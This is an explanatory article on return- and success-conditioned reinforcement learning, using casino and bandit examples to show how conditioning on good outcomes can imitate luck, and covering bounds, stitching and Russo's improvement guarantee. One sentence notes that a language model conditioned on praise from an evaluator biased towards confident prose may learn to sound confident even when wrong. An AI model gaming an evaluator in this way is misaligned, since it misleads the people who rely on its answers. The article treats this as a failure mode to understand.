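# When conditioning a policy on good outcomes teaches luck instead of competence

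## What conditioning a policy on a good outcome means

Outcome conditioning is a family of methods for training a decision-making program from records of past behaviour. The program learns to predict which actions came before which outcomes. The user then gives it a good outcome as input and carries out the actions it predicts. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward, but they use the same training procedure as ordinary prediction. Engineers have used them to control simulated robots, play video games and fine-tune language models.

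Suppose a casino keeps a log of 1,000 visitors who each arrive with $100. Eight hundred of them take a $5 welcome voucher and leave with $105. The other 200 stake everything on a wager that pays out $1,000 one time in twenty, so ten of them leave with $1,000 and 190 leave with nothing. We then train a program to predict what a visitor did from the amount they took home, and use its prediction for $1,000 as our policy. All ten visitors who left with $1,000 made the wager, so the policy is to make the wager. It leaves us with $50 on average, less than half of what we would have had by taking the voucher. The prediction is accurate, and a longer log would not change it, because any further visitors who left with $1,000 would also have made the wager.

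Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a test environment on the same pattern. One of its three actions always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with a negative average reward. Each action makes up a third of the log.

### The terms

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. The state is the information available to the policy when it acts, which may include the whole history of the episode so far. The behaviour policy, β, is the policy that produced the training data, and it is often a mixture of several policies. In the casino, β gives the voucher a probability of 0.8 and the wager 0.2, but individual visitors need not have chosen at random. When several policies produced the log, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) recommends including the full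 history in the state, since a single rule based only on the present moment may not describe such data.

A trajectory is one recorded episode of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the total of those rewards, g = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H for an episode of H steps. Some definitions discount each reward, multiplying it by a factor that shrinks with delay. The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. If we count the money taken home as the reward, a big winner's return is $1,000, while the expected return of always making the wager is $50.

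How much those two numbers can differ depends on the environment. In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always leads to the same reward and next state, so repeating a good trajectory's actions from the same starting state produces the same return. In a stochastic environment, part of each return is luck, meaning the part determined by chance events that the agent's actions do not control. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or close to it, unlike holding a conversation, driving a car or finding one's way through an unfamiliar place. Some of the randomness in these tasks is only apparent, because facts hidden from the agent look like chance to it.

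Most of the work discussed here uses offline data, a fixed log that the learner cannot add to. In the online setting, the policy acts, collects new trajectories and trains again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives examples of why people use offline data. A hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, a central bank cannot try out interest-rate schedules, and a firm with ten years of transaction records may want a better pricing rule without running new experiments on its customers.

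### The recipe

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, set out the general form, and it has three steps.

The first step is to label each timestep of each trajectory with the outcome that followed. The outcome can be any function of the trajectory, such as the return, a place the agent later reached, whether it succeeded, or a sentence of written criticism. Poor data is useful because the labels are assigned in hindsight, so the agent need not have been aiming for the outcome. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observed in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that a trajectory with a mediocre return is a good demonstration of how to get a mediocre return.

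The second step is to train by supervised learning, that is, by fitting a model to examples for which the right answer is known. The input is the state together with the outcome label, and the right answer is the action in the log. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the quantity to minimise as

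−Σ log π(a_t | s_t, g),

summed over every step t of every trajectory. It is large when the model gives low probability to the actions in the log. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimum is P_β(a | s, g): how often the behaviour policy took action a among the cases where the state was s and the return turned out to be g. (How this relates to β itself is a matter of one line of probability, and it allows the conditioned policy to be worked out in advance.) In the casino these frequencies are easy to read off. Among visitors who left with $1,000 the share who made the wager is 1. Among those who left with $105 it is 0. Among those who left with nothing it is 1 again, so a request for the worst outcome in the log and a request for the best one produce the same action.

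In the third step, the user gives the policy a target return at run time, and the policy samples actions conditioned on that target. In longer episodes, the target must be updated as rewards arrive. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) subtracts each reward from the target, so a target of 10 becomes 7 after a reward of 3. It labels the training data to match, using the "return-to-go", which is the sum of the rewards still to come. The user can choose a very high target. One option in the earliest version of the method was to set it to twice the highest return ever achieved. Rawat describes a target far above anything in the log as a request to extrapolate, and the training objective does not constrain how the policy responds to such a target.

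Chen and colleagues also give an example in which the recipe looks sensible. The task is to find the shortest path to a goal in a fixed network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. The log contains only random walks. Some happen to reach the goal quickly, and hindsight labelling marks each of their moves with the small number of steps that remained. A policy conditioned on the highest possible return at each point will choose those moves. The random walks found short paths by luck, but the luck lay in the choice of moves, which a policy can repeat, whereas in the casino it lay in the wager's result, which no choice of action can reproduce.

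A simpler variant removes the conditioning input and imitates only the trajectories labelled successful. This is success conditioning, which Russo sums up as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". With unlimited data, it yields the same policy as training on everything with a success flag and then setting the flag to "success", because both reproduce the frequencies of actions among successful trajectories. With limited data, the two policies can differ, because a model also trained on the failures may learn something from them about how actions vary with the situation.

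### Estimating how good an action is

The older and more common approach in reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is on average. Its central quantity is the Q-function, Q_π(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The value function, V_π(s), is the average of Q over the actions that π would take. In the casino, Q is $50 for the wager and $105 for the voucher, so a learner that takes the action with the larger Q picks up the voucher. The $50 average includes the 190 losers, whom a learner leaves out when it conditions on $1,000.

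Both approaches therefore use the same log, but a value estimate uses the outcomes, good and bad, that followed a given action, while a conditioned policy learns which actions preceded a given outcome.

With one decision per episode, averaging is enough to estimate Q. Estimation is harder over many steps, and most methods use bootstrapping, which sets the estimate for one state to the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. This lets a learner combine good stretches from different trajectories, but it also spreads errors from one estimate to another. Offline data make this worse because choosing the action with the highest Q tends to favor actions that are rare in the log, where there is little data to correct an overestimate. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, divides offline methods into two broad families by how they handle this problem.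 One estimates values and deliberately keeps them low where data are thin, and the other treats trajectories as sequences to predict and conditions on the return.

### How the family grew

Two groups published the idea in December 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the learner rewards as commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of having it predict them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments. Kumar and colleagues independently developed reward-conditioned policies, which alternate between training on all recent data and collecting more with a new target. One version conditions on the return. The other conditions on the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the average for its state, which again requires a value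 estimate.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues moved the method to offline data with the Decision Transformer. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action from a running sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. Later that year, Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small network that takes the state and the outcome together as input. They also coined the name RvS, for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, to cover conditioning, filtering and weighting the data by quality.

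Filtering has also developed separately, largely among people who would not call their work return conditioning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, engineers draw many outputs from a generative model, discard the poor ones and train further on the rest. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, list this alongside the post-training of large language models and robots that fine-tune on their own successful practice sessions. Russo adds STaR, which trains a language model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning reached the right answer, and one stage of training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

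The newest branch conditions on verbal feedback. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a language model to produce responses given the feedback those responses received, then prompt it with positive feedback. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rank ways of training on language by how much they compress it, and place feedback conditioning at the least compressed end because it keeps the whole critique.

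### Why people use it

Much of the appeal of conditioning a policy comes from supervised learning, which tends to be stable and to improve with more data and computing power. By contrast, Brandfonbrener and colleagues repeat the common complaint that deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and hard to replicate. Emmons and colleagues note that value-based methods have guarantees under certain assumptions but in practice tend to need complicated tricks to keep training stable. A conditioned policy needs only one model and one loss, and a team that already trains transformers can reuse its tools.

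Leaving out value estimates also avoids bootstrapping, so errors can't spread from one estimate to the next. Discounting becomes optional, which Schmidhuber counts as a gain, as do Chen and colleagues, because discounting changes the problem and can make a policy short-sighted. For language models, conditioning on verbal feedback also keeps distinctions that a score can lose. Luo and colleagues note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8.

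However, a conditioned policy does not store an action's average value, so inspecting the casino program would not show that the wager it chooses most often is worth $50 on average.

Schmidhuber addressed the difficulty early. In a section on probabilistic environments, he proposed stating commands in expected rewards instead of the rewards that happened to occur. He wrote that dynamic programming could supply those expectations when chance also affects the next state, which in effect brings back value estimation. He also suggested telling the learner the time step, so that it "is not misled by a few lucky past experiences". Most later systems still conditioned on plain returns or success.

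Anyone who trains such a policy, or decides whether to trust one, therefore needs to know when "act as if you will succeed" gives the actions that cause success. Dice are the most obvious case where it may not. Russo writes that a policy imitating successful trajectories copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". Hidden information can also mislead a policy. A driver who heard the traffic report may take a side road and arrive early, and a policy that copies the turn without hearing the report will take it on the wrong days. Biased evaluation is another cause. An evaluator who favors confident prose will praise confident answers, including wrong ones, and a model conditioned on praise may learn to sound confident. All of these problems can occur even when the log is accurate and the prediction is perfect.

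## Calculating what a conditioned policy will do

An ideally trained return-conditioned policy copies frequencies from the log, so a short calculation can predict what it will do in a small problem. The same reasoning explains many failures in problems too large to work out by hand.

### The reweighting formula

Take one state s and consider how often the behaviour policy β takes action a there and goes on to get return g. Probability theory offers two ways to write this. Starting from the action, β takes a with probability β(a | s), and return g then follows with probability P_β(g | s, a). Starting from the return, g occurs with probability P_β(g | s), and in those cases the action was a with probability P_β(a | s, g). Both products describe the same event, so

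β(a | s) × P_β(g | s, a) = P_β(g | s) × P_β(a | s, g).

Dividing by P_β(g | s) gives Bayes' rule:

P_β(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P_β(g | s, a) / P_β(g | s).

The left-hand side is the conditioned policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the right-hand side as a reweighting of the behaviour policy. Each action's old probability is multiplied by the ratio of how often the target return follows that action to how often it occurs overall. In the casino, a visitor makes the wager with probability 0.2, a wager leads to $1,000 with probability 0.05, and a visitor leaves with $1,000 with probability 0.01. The conditioned policy therefore wagers with probability 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 1, which matches the direct count from the log.

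The formula does not include an action's average return. Suppose one action returns exactly 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 11. With a target of 10, the policy takes the first action every time, because the second never leads to a return of exactly 10. A trained network will follow this rule somewhat less strictly because it treats nearby returns alike, but how much less depends on the network and is hard to predict.

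The Q-function averages all the returns that followed an action, while the conditioned policy uses only how likely the target return was after that action, multiplied by how often β took the action.

The formula also depends on what β did after the first action. In a multi-step episode, P_β(g | s, a) is the chance of reaching g if the behaviour policy makes all the later decisions. If β usually blundered after an excellent first move, that move rarely preceded a high return, so it gets little weight.

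### Three actions and four targets

Paster and colleagues built their gambling environment so that the formula gives a bad answer for every target. The large gamble pays +5 or −15 with equal probability, averaging −5. The small gamble pays +1 or −6 with equal probability, averaging −2.5. The third action always pays 1. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time, averaging about −2.17. The log contains four distinct returns, so there are four targets to try.

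| Target return | What the policy does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | always the large gamble | −5 |
| −6 | always the small gamble | −2.5 |
| 1 | small gamble one time in three, sure reward otherwise | −0.17 |
| 5 | always the large gamble | −5 |

For a target of 1, the relevant trajectories are those that received 1. A third of the log took the small gamble, and half of those trajectories won and received 1. Another third took the sure reward, and all of those received 1. Half the log therefore received 1, and a third of that half had gambled. The policy copies this ratio, so it gambles a third of the time. The small gamble averages −2.5, so the policy's average result is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, even though the user asked for 1 and an available action always gives it.

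One of Rawat's conditions for return conditioning to find the best policy is that each return should correspond to a single optimal action. Here, two actions can produce a return of 1, and the formula favours the reliable one only in proportion to how often it led to 1. A target of 5 gives a worse result, because only the large gamble ever returns 5. The policy therefore takes the worst action available and does less than half as well as the behaviour policy it learned from.

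More data would only bring the estimated frequencies closer to one third and two thirds. Paster and colleagues trace the problem to selecting trajectories by their return. The small gamble won in every trajectory that received 1, because the selection removed every loss. No policy could produce that set of trajectories in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert demonstrations.

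The mix of actions in the log matters more than the log's size. If 98% of the trajectories had taken the sure reward and 1% had taken each gamble, a target of 1 would give an average return of 0.98. A target of 5 would still give an average of −5, because only the gambles, however rare, can produce a return of 5.

A longer log can make the policy worse if the user sets the target to the best return in the log. In a log of ten casino visitors, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone left with $1,000. If nobody did, the best return is almost certainly $105, so the policy will take the voucher. In a log of 1,000 visitors, someone almost certainly left with $1,000, so the policy will make the wager.

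### The gap between the target and the result

Very rare wins make the gap larger. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compare an action that has a 1% chance of leading to 100 with an action that always leads to 10. A policy conditioned on 100 takes the first action, which is worth 1 on average. It would reliably get 100 only if it could also choose the 1% event, which the environment determines. They argue that a good policy should maximise over its own actions and average over everything else.

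Yang and colleagues call a conditioned policy consistent if its average result equals the result predicted for its conditioning input. When the input is a target return, the natural prediction is the target itself. The long shot's average result misses its target by 99. In the gambling environment, none of the four targets gives a consistent policy, and the two lowest produce results well above the target.

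Consistency lets the user control a policy by choosing the target return, but it does not by itself make the policy good, since a policy that reliably delivers a poor return on request is also consistent. In Yang and colleagues' example, a target of 10 gives a consistent policy and the better action, so a user who knew that 100 was a fluke could fix the problem by asking for a lower return.

### How much chance the method tolerates

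Few environments are perfectly deterministic, so it helps to know how much chance is too much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so that no return can exceed H. They assume unlimited data and three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's trajectories achieve the target return.
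- **Near-determinism.** Every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else happening is at most ε.
- **A running target.** The user subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, as the Decision Transformer does.

Under these conditions, the policy's average return falls short of the average target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

For a ten-step episode with a 0.001 chance of a surprise at each step and a target that 5% of trajectories reach, the bound is 0.001 × (20 + 2) × 100 = 2.2. That may be acceptable when the largest possible return is 10. If only 0.1% of trajectories reach the target, the bound rises to 100.2, which is uninformative because no policy can fall short by more than 10.

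A rough count explains the terms. Out of 10,000 such trajectories, about 100 contain a surprise. If 500 trajectories reached the target, up to 100 of them may have been lucky, so the policy may copy actions that normally fail in a fifth of its episodes. Each failure reduces the return by at most 10, so the average loss is at most 2. The remaining 0.2 allows for surprises that disrupt the policy's own episodes. If only ten trajectories reached the target, all ten may have been lucky.

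The bound is informative only if ε(1/α + 2)H is less than 1. When surprises are rare, α must exceed about εH, which is roughly the chance that an episode contains a surprise. As a rule of thumb, returns as good as the target must be more common in the log than episodes with a surprise. With ε = 0.001, the target must occur in a little over 1% of trajectories for ten steps and in more than 12.5% for 100 steps. The casino fails this test because the wager pays off unexpectedly 5% of the time, but only 1% of visitors leave with $1,000.

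The bound describes the worst case, in which surprises help trajectories reach the target. Many real surprises make the target harder to reach. For example, a robot's occasional motor failures make high returns rarer but cause few of them. A designer who knows that chance events mostly lower returns in a task can expect a smaller shortfall than the bound allows.

The theorem compares the policy with its target, which may be well below what is possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that some target brings the policy within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best possible policy. In a fully deterministic environment, the conditioned policy is optimal if the target equals the best achievable return from each starting state and the behaviour policy has any chance above zero of achieving it. To set this target, the user must know the best achievable return in advance, which a method that estimates values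 does not require.

### Why a random starting state does no harm

Near-determinism restricts only what happens after an action. The starting state can still be random, as when a robot begins each episode in a randomly chosen position.

Every term in the reweighting formula is conditional on s, so the formula compares actions only with other actions taken from the same state. The probability that an episode starts in that state does not affect the comparison. Trajectories that have high returns because they began close to the goal therefore have no influence on what the policy does when it begins far away.

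This works only if the policy can observe the starting state. If the log leaves out a fact about the start that affects the return, the policy can't distinguish that fact's effect from chance. The target must also suit the starting state. Suppose an agent loses 1 for each step to a goal and begins either 3 or 30 steps away. A target of −3 is right for the near start, but no trajectory from the far start achieved it, so the formula is undefined there. The right target for the far start is −30.

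### A case where no target works

Lowering the target fixed the long-shot example, and it also works in a similar example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. One action always gives a reward slightly below 1, and the other gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability. A policy conditioned on a target of 1 takes the second action, but lowering the target to the first action's reward makes it take the first. They then construct a problem in which no change of target helps.

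The example is a bandit, a problem with a single decision, in which every reward is 0 or 1. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the bad action does so with probability ε. The behaviour policy takes the good action with probability ε and the bad action the rest of the time.

With ε = 0.1, a log of 1,000 trajectories contains 100 good actions, of which 90 succeeded, and 900 bad actions, of which 90 also succeeded. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses between them with equal probability. Its average reward is 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the log, selects the bad action about 99% of the time, for an average reward of 0.11.

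Making the environment more predictable does not help. With ε = 0.01, the good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time, so the successes are still split equally between the good and bad actions. The conditioned policy's average reward stays at 0.5, while the best possible reward rises to 0.99. This is consistent with the bound, because the share of successful trajectories shrinks along with ε.

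The conditioned policy does poorly here because the behaviour policy rarely took the good action. When ε = 0.1, success is nine times as likely after the good action as after the bad one, but the behaviour policy took the bad action nine times as often. These factors cancel in the formula, so the conditioned policy takes both actions equally often. Value estimation avoids this problem because it averages the outcomes of each action separately, and would give 0.9 and 0.1 however often each action occurred.

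Yang and colleagues ran this bandit as an experiment. They drew 1,000 samples for each of several values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and trained tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each case and so avoid neural network error. Return conditioning favored neither action at any value of ε, and neither did plain imitation of the successful samples. Their own method, which removes information about chance from the conditioning input, came close to the best possible reward for every ε.

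Even so, the conditioned policy earns an average reward of 0.5, much better than the behaviour policy's 0.18 when ε = 0.1. This fits Russo's analysis of conditioning on success as a form of policy improvement. In the gambling environment, however, conditioning on a target of 5 did worse than the behaviour policy. The target there was one particular return, and reaching it was a poor measure of how much an action earns.

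### Good returns that the log almost never contains

Coverage remains a problem even when the environment is deterministic. The guarantee for such environments assumes unlimited data, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how much data it can require.

Their example amounts to a choice between two machines. The good machine gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses its button, and the poor machine gives 0.5. If the agent stops pressing, the rewards end for the rest of the episode. Only the behaviour policy is random. It keeps pressing with probability 0.1 at the good machine and 0.5 at the poor one.

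To get a return of k, the behaviour policy must press k times in a row at the good machine or 2k times in a row at the poor one. Ignoring constant factors, the probabilities are 0.1^k and 0.25^k. For a return of 5, that is about 1 in 100,000 at the good machine and 1 in 1,000 at the poor one. A policy conditioned on 5 will therefore nearly always choose the poor machine. Raising the target makes that choice even more likely until the target passes H/2, the most the poor machine can return. Above H/2, the policy chooses the good machine.

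A trajectory with such a return needs about H/2 presses in a row at the good machine, and the behaviour policy produces one roughly once every 10^(H/2) attempts. That is 100,000 trajectories for a ten-step episode and ten billion for a 20-step episode.

A learner that estimates values could solve the same problem with a small log. One in ten of the trajectories that choose the good machine contains at least one press there. From these, the learner can estimate that a press gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine running, then calculate the total reward for 20 presses. Return conditioning requires the whole winning sequence to appear in one trajectory.

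Coverage also affects how well a network can approximate the ideal policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the return lost through imperfect training by

(C/α) × H² × √(2L),

where L is the average prediction error and C is the largest factor by which the conditioned policy visits a state more often than the behaviour policy did. Here α is the share of trajectories that achieve the target from each state along the way. In their analysis, the part of this loss due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the user raises the target to one that is ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether this rate is the best possible, so the true cost may be lower.

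They also tested the effect with neural networks. In their simulation, a point moved around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The log held 100 random walks that drifted towards the top right. They gave the same task three different reward functions:

- With a dense reward, which rose smoothly as the point neared the goal, the return-conditioned policies did well, although the best value-based method did better.
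- With a sparse reward, which paid 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, they struggled.
- With a penalty of −1 in a ring around the goal, they did not achieve positive returns at all.

The ring was larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually lost more on the way than it gained there. Hardly any trajectory in the log had a positive return, and the returns provided little signal for learning to approach the goal.

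### Joining parts of different trajectories

A log may contain every step of an excellent route, but in different trajectories. One trajectory may begin well and end badly, while another begins elsewhere, passes through a place the first one visited, and ends well. Researchers call the ability to combine the good start with the good ending stitching.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem that has two decisions. Some trajectories start at A and earn nothing. Half of these move to a junction, where they always take the bad action. The other trajectories start elsewhere, pass through the same junction, take the good action and earn 1. The best plan from A is to go to the junction and take the good action.

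A return-conditioned policy starting from A cannot find this plan. No trajectory from A earned 1, so the formula is undefined for that target. With a target of 0, the policy goes to the junction half the time. Its target there is still 0, so it takes the bad action, as the trajectories that earned 0 did. The user could make half of the episodes succeed by changing the target to 1 at the junction, but this breaks the rule of subtracting rewards from a running target. Changing the target also fails for a Decision Transformer, which takes the whole history as input, because no trajectory that began at A earned 1.

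*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general reason. In a deterministic environment, the policy can do no better than the best single trajectory if the initial target must be a return that occurs in the log and each later target must be the previous one minus the reward just received. In the paper's example, three trajectories of three steps have returns of 80, 81 and 75. Return conditioning can reach 81 by repeating the second trajectory. Taking the first action from that trajectory and the last two from the third would earn more, but no target produces that combination.

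Liu and colleagues propose dropping the subtraction rule and instead conditioning the policy, at each step, on the highest remaining return that any logged trajectory achieved from the current state. In the junction example, the policy would be conditioned on a return of 1 at the junction and take the good action. They prove that when each reward is a fixed function of state and action, the resulting policy is at least as good as any that follows the rule. The change is risky where chance strongly influences returns, because the highest return from a state may have been the luckiest, like the $1,000 that the method would use as its target in the casino.

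A neural network might avoid these limits by generalising, since it gives an output even for returns it has never seen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on two more logs for the moving point, with a wall added. In the easier log, every trajectory from the starting area moved towards a region where other trajectories led to the goal. The RvS policy, which takes only the current state and target as input, did nearly as well as the value-based methods. Its target gave it no useful guidance at first, so it copied the behaviour policy, which happened to lead the right way. The Decision Transformer failed completely. In the harder log, many trajectories from the starting area went in the wrong direction, and the RvS policy did no better than imitating the best trajectories.

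More recent work suggests that network size matters more for stitching than researchers had assumed. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes to target positions on a grid. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, they practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move them all.

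Some agents learned by bootstrapping and others from complete observed returns, which many researchers had thought insufficient for stitching. Both kinds could stitch to some extent. Bootstrapping had a small advantage, but network size made a much bigger difference. Performance in the diagonal test fell quickly as the number of boxes grew.

The experiment weakens the case that stitching requires bootstrapping. But all of these agents estimated values and collected their own data in a deterministic environment, so it remains open whether a large network trained by plain return conditioning would stitch.

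How well return conditioning performs on standard benchmarks depends on the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared it with value-based methods on D4RL, a public collection of logs for offline learning. The value-based methods outperformed it on most of the logs they chose, and by the widest margin in mazes where a method had to combine parts of different trajectories to steer a simulated four-legged robot. These mazes are deterministic, so luck cannot explain the difference there.

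Return conditioning did better on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The log for this task held only 25 human demonstrations, all of fairly high quality, and one of the value-based methods was very unstable on so little data. The value-based methods recovered on a log of 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task.

### A checklist for plain return conditioning

Plain return conditioning is a reasonable choice if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

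1. **Does the same action in the same state nearly always have the same result?** Repeat some actions in a simulator, or find near-identical situations in the log and compare what followed. Use the differences to estimate ε.
2. **Is the target common enough?** For each kind of starting state, count the share of trajectories that achieved the target. It should be well above εH. In a long episode, a target that appears only a handful of times is a warning even if ε is zero.
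3. **Do the actions that led to the target also have good averages?** Group the trajectories that achieved the target by their important decisions. Then look up every other trajectory that made the same decisions, including the failures, and compare the average returns.
4. **Would the best single trajectory from each starting state be good enough?** If the task requires something better than any complete trajectory in the log, choose a method that can stitch.
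5. **Does the policy observe what it needs to?** Its input should include any fact about the start that affects the return, and the target should suit that start and fall as rewards arrive.

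## Choosing what counts as success

In the gambling environment, conditioning on a return of 5 made the policy worse than the one it learned from, while in the two-armed bandit, conditioning on a reward of 1 nearly tripled the success rate. Chance plays a large part in both problems. But every reward in the bandit is 0 or 1, so an action's chance of earning a 1 equals its average reward, and the action most likely to earn a 1 is also the best on average. In the gambling environment, the action most likely to return 5 has the worst average return.

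Russo proves a general result for requests like the one in the bandit example, where every trajectory either succeeds or fails and the user wants to raise the success rate. A policy that exactly copies the action frequencies of the successful trajectories succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy, no matter how random the environment is.

### Why copying successes does not lower the success rate

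When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) and Q(s, a) are the behaviour policy's chances of success, and the reweighting formula becomes

π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s),

where π₊ is the success-conditioned policy. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

To find out whether this helps, average Q over the actions the new policy takes:

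Σ π₊(a | s) Q(s, a) = Σ β(a | s) Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s).

Var(Q) is the variance of Q over the actions β draws in that state. Variance is never negative, so if the new policy makes one decision and β makes all the later ones, the chance of success is at least V(s). The same holds at every later decision, so using the new policy for every decision cannot lower the success rate either.

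The formula also limits how fast the policy can change. Since Q cannot exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V(s). If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, an action it takes 1% of the time can rise to 2% at most, even if that action always succeeds.

### Action-influence

The size of the improvement depends on how much the success rate varies with the action β happens to draw. Russo measures this with the action-influence,

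I(s) = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²,

again taken over β's actions. It is zero if β always takes the same action or if all its actions succeed equally often. Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every state:

Σ π₊(a | s) A(s, a) / V(s) = χ²(π₊ ‖ β) = I(s).

On the left is the relative improvement from one decision, where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage. In the middle is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved:

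χ²(π ‖ β) = Σ (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s).

So the policy changes only as much as it improves. The divergence is a useful diagnostic because calculating it requires no new trajectories.

Russo's example of a poor result is a bandit with two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. Of its successes, 49.5% came from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one, so the conditioned policy pulls the arms in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so one step of conditioning achieves 1% of the possible improvement.

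All three quantities are 0.0001 here. The success rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)². Each arm's probability moved by 0.005, so the divergence is 2 × 0.005² / 0.5. The success rate rose by 0.00005, which is 0.0001 of its starting value of 0.5.

There can be much to gain even when the influence is small. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a perfect action once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise takes actions that succeed half the time. The influence is about 0.001 because the perfect action is rare. Conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5005 to about 0.501, although always taking the perfect action would raise it to 1.

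Small gains add up over a longer episode. The relative improvement in the overall success rate is approximately the sum of the influences at the states a successful trajectory visits, so ten decisions with an influence of 0.01 each would give about 10%.

### A step whose size the data set

Russo also shows that success conditioning solves an optimisation problem of a familiar kind. Trust-region methods improve a policy by looking for the best change within a limited distance of the current policy. They need the limit because they predict the effect of a change from data that the current policy collected, and the prediction becomes unreliable for a very different policy. The success-conditioned policy is the exact solution to this problem:

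maximise Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a)

subject to Σ_s d⁺(s) χ²(π ‖ β) ≤ Σ_s d⁺(s) I(s).

Here d(s) is the average number of visits to state s in an episode under β, and d⁺(s) is the same average over successful episodes only. The first line is the predicted improvement. The second line limits the total movement to the total action-influence.

In success conditioning, an engineer filters a log for successes and fine-tunes the policy on what remains. This is a trust-region step, though the engineer usually hasn't set one up. The log determines how far the policy moves, whereas in standard trust-region algorithms such as TRPO and its approximation PPO, the engineer chooses how far it may move.

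The measure of distance matters too. TRPO's measure heavily penalises a policy for dropping actions that the old policy took. The chi-squared divergence allows a policy to drop actions, but penalises moving probability onto rare ones. The divergence of a policy that always takes action a is 1/β(a) − 1. If β takes three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the divergence is about 1 for always taking one of the common actions and 49 for always taking the rare one.

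Other trust-region methods use the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also discourages rare actions but much less strongly. If an action's original probability is δ, the highest probability a policy can give it under a fixed divergence limit shrinks like 1/log(1/δ) with KL and like √δ with chi-squared. For a one-in-a-million action, these are about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors. Success conditioning is therefore a poor way to promote an excellent action that the behaviour policy almost never tried.

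### Turning graded returns into success labels

Most tasks have graded returns, so someone has to decide which trajectories count as successes. Russo gives a conversion that keeps the guarantee. It rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then draws one random label for each trajectory, with a probability of success equal to its rescaled return. A trajectory with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of counting as a success. Any policy's success rate under these labels equals its average rescaled return, so the labels preserve the original objective.

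In the casino, a payout of $0 becomes a success probability of 0, and $1,000 becomes 1. Each of the 800 visitors who took the voucher has a success probability of 0.105, so about 84 of them count as successes, along with all ten big winners and none of the 190 losers. Of these 94 successes, 84 took the voucher, so the policy takes it 89% of the time instead of 80%. The average amount taken home rises from $94 to about $99, whereas conditioning on $1,000 with the same log lowered it to $50.

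The ten lucky winners are still in the training data. They do no harm because the voucher-takers now appear beside them, and the wager contributes successes in proportion to its average payout.

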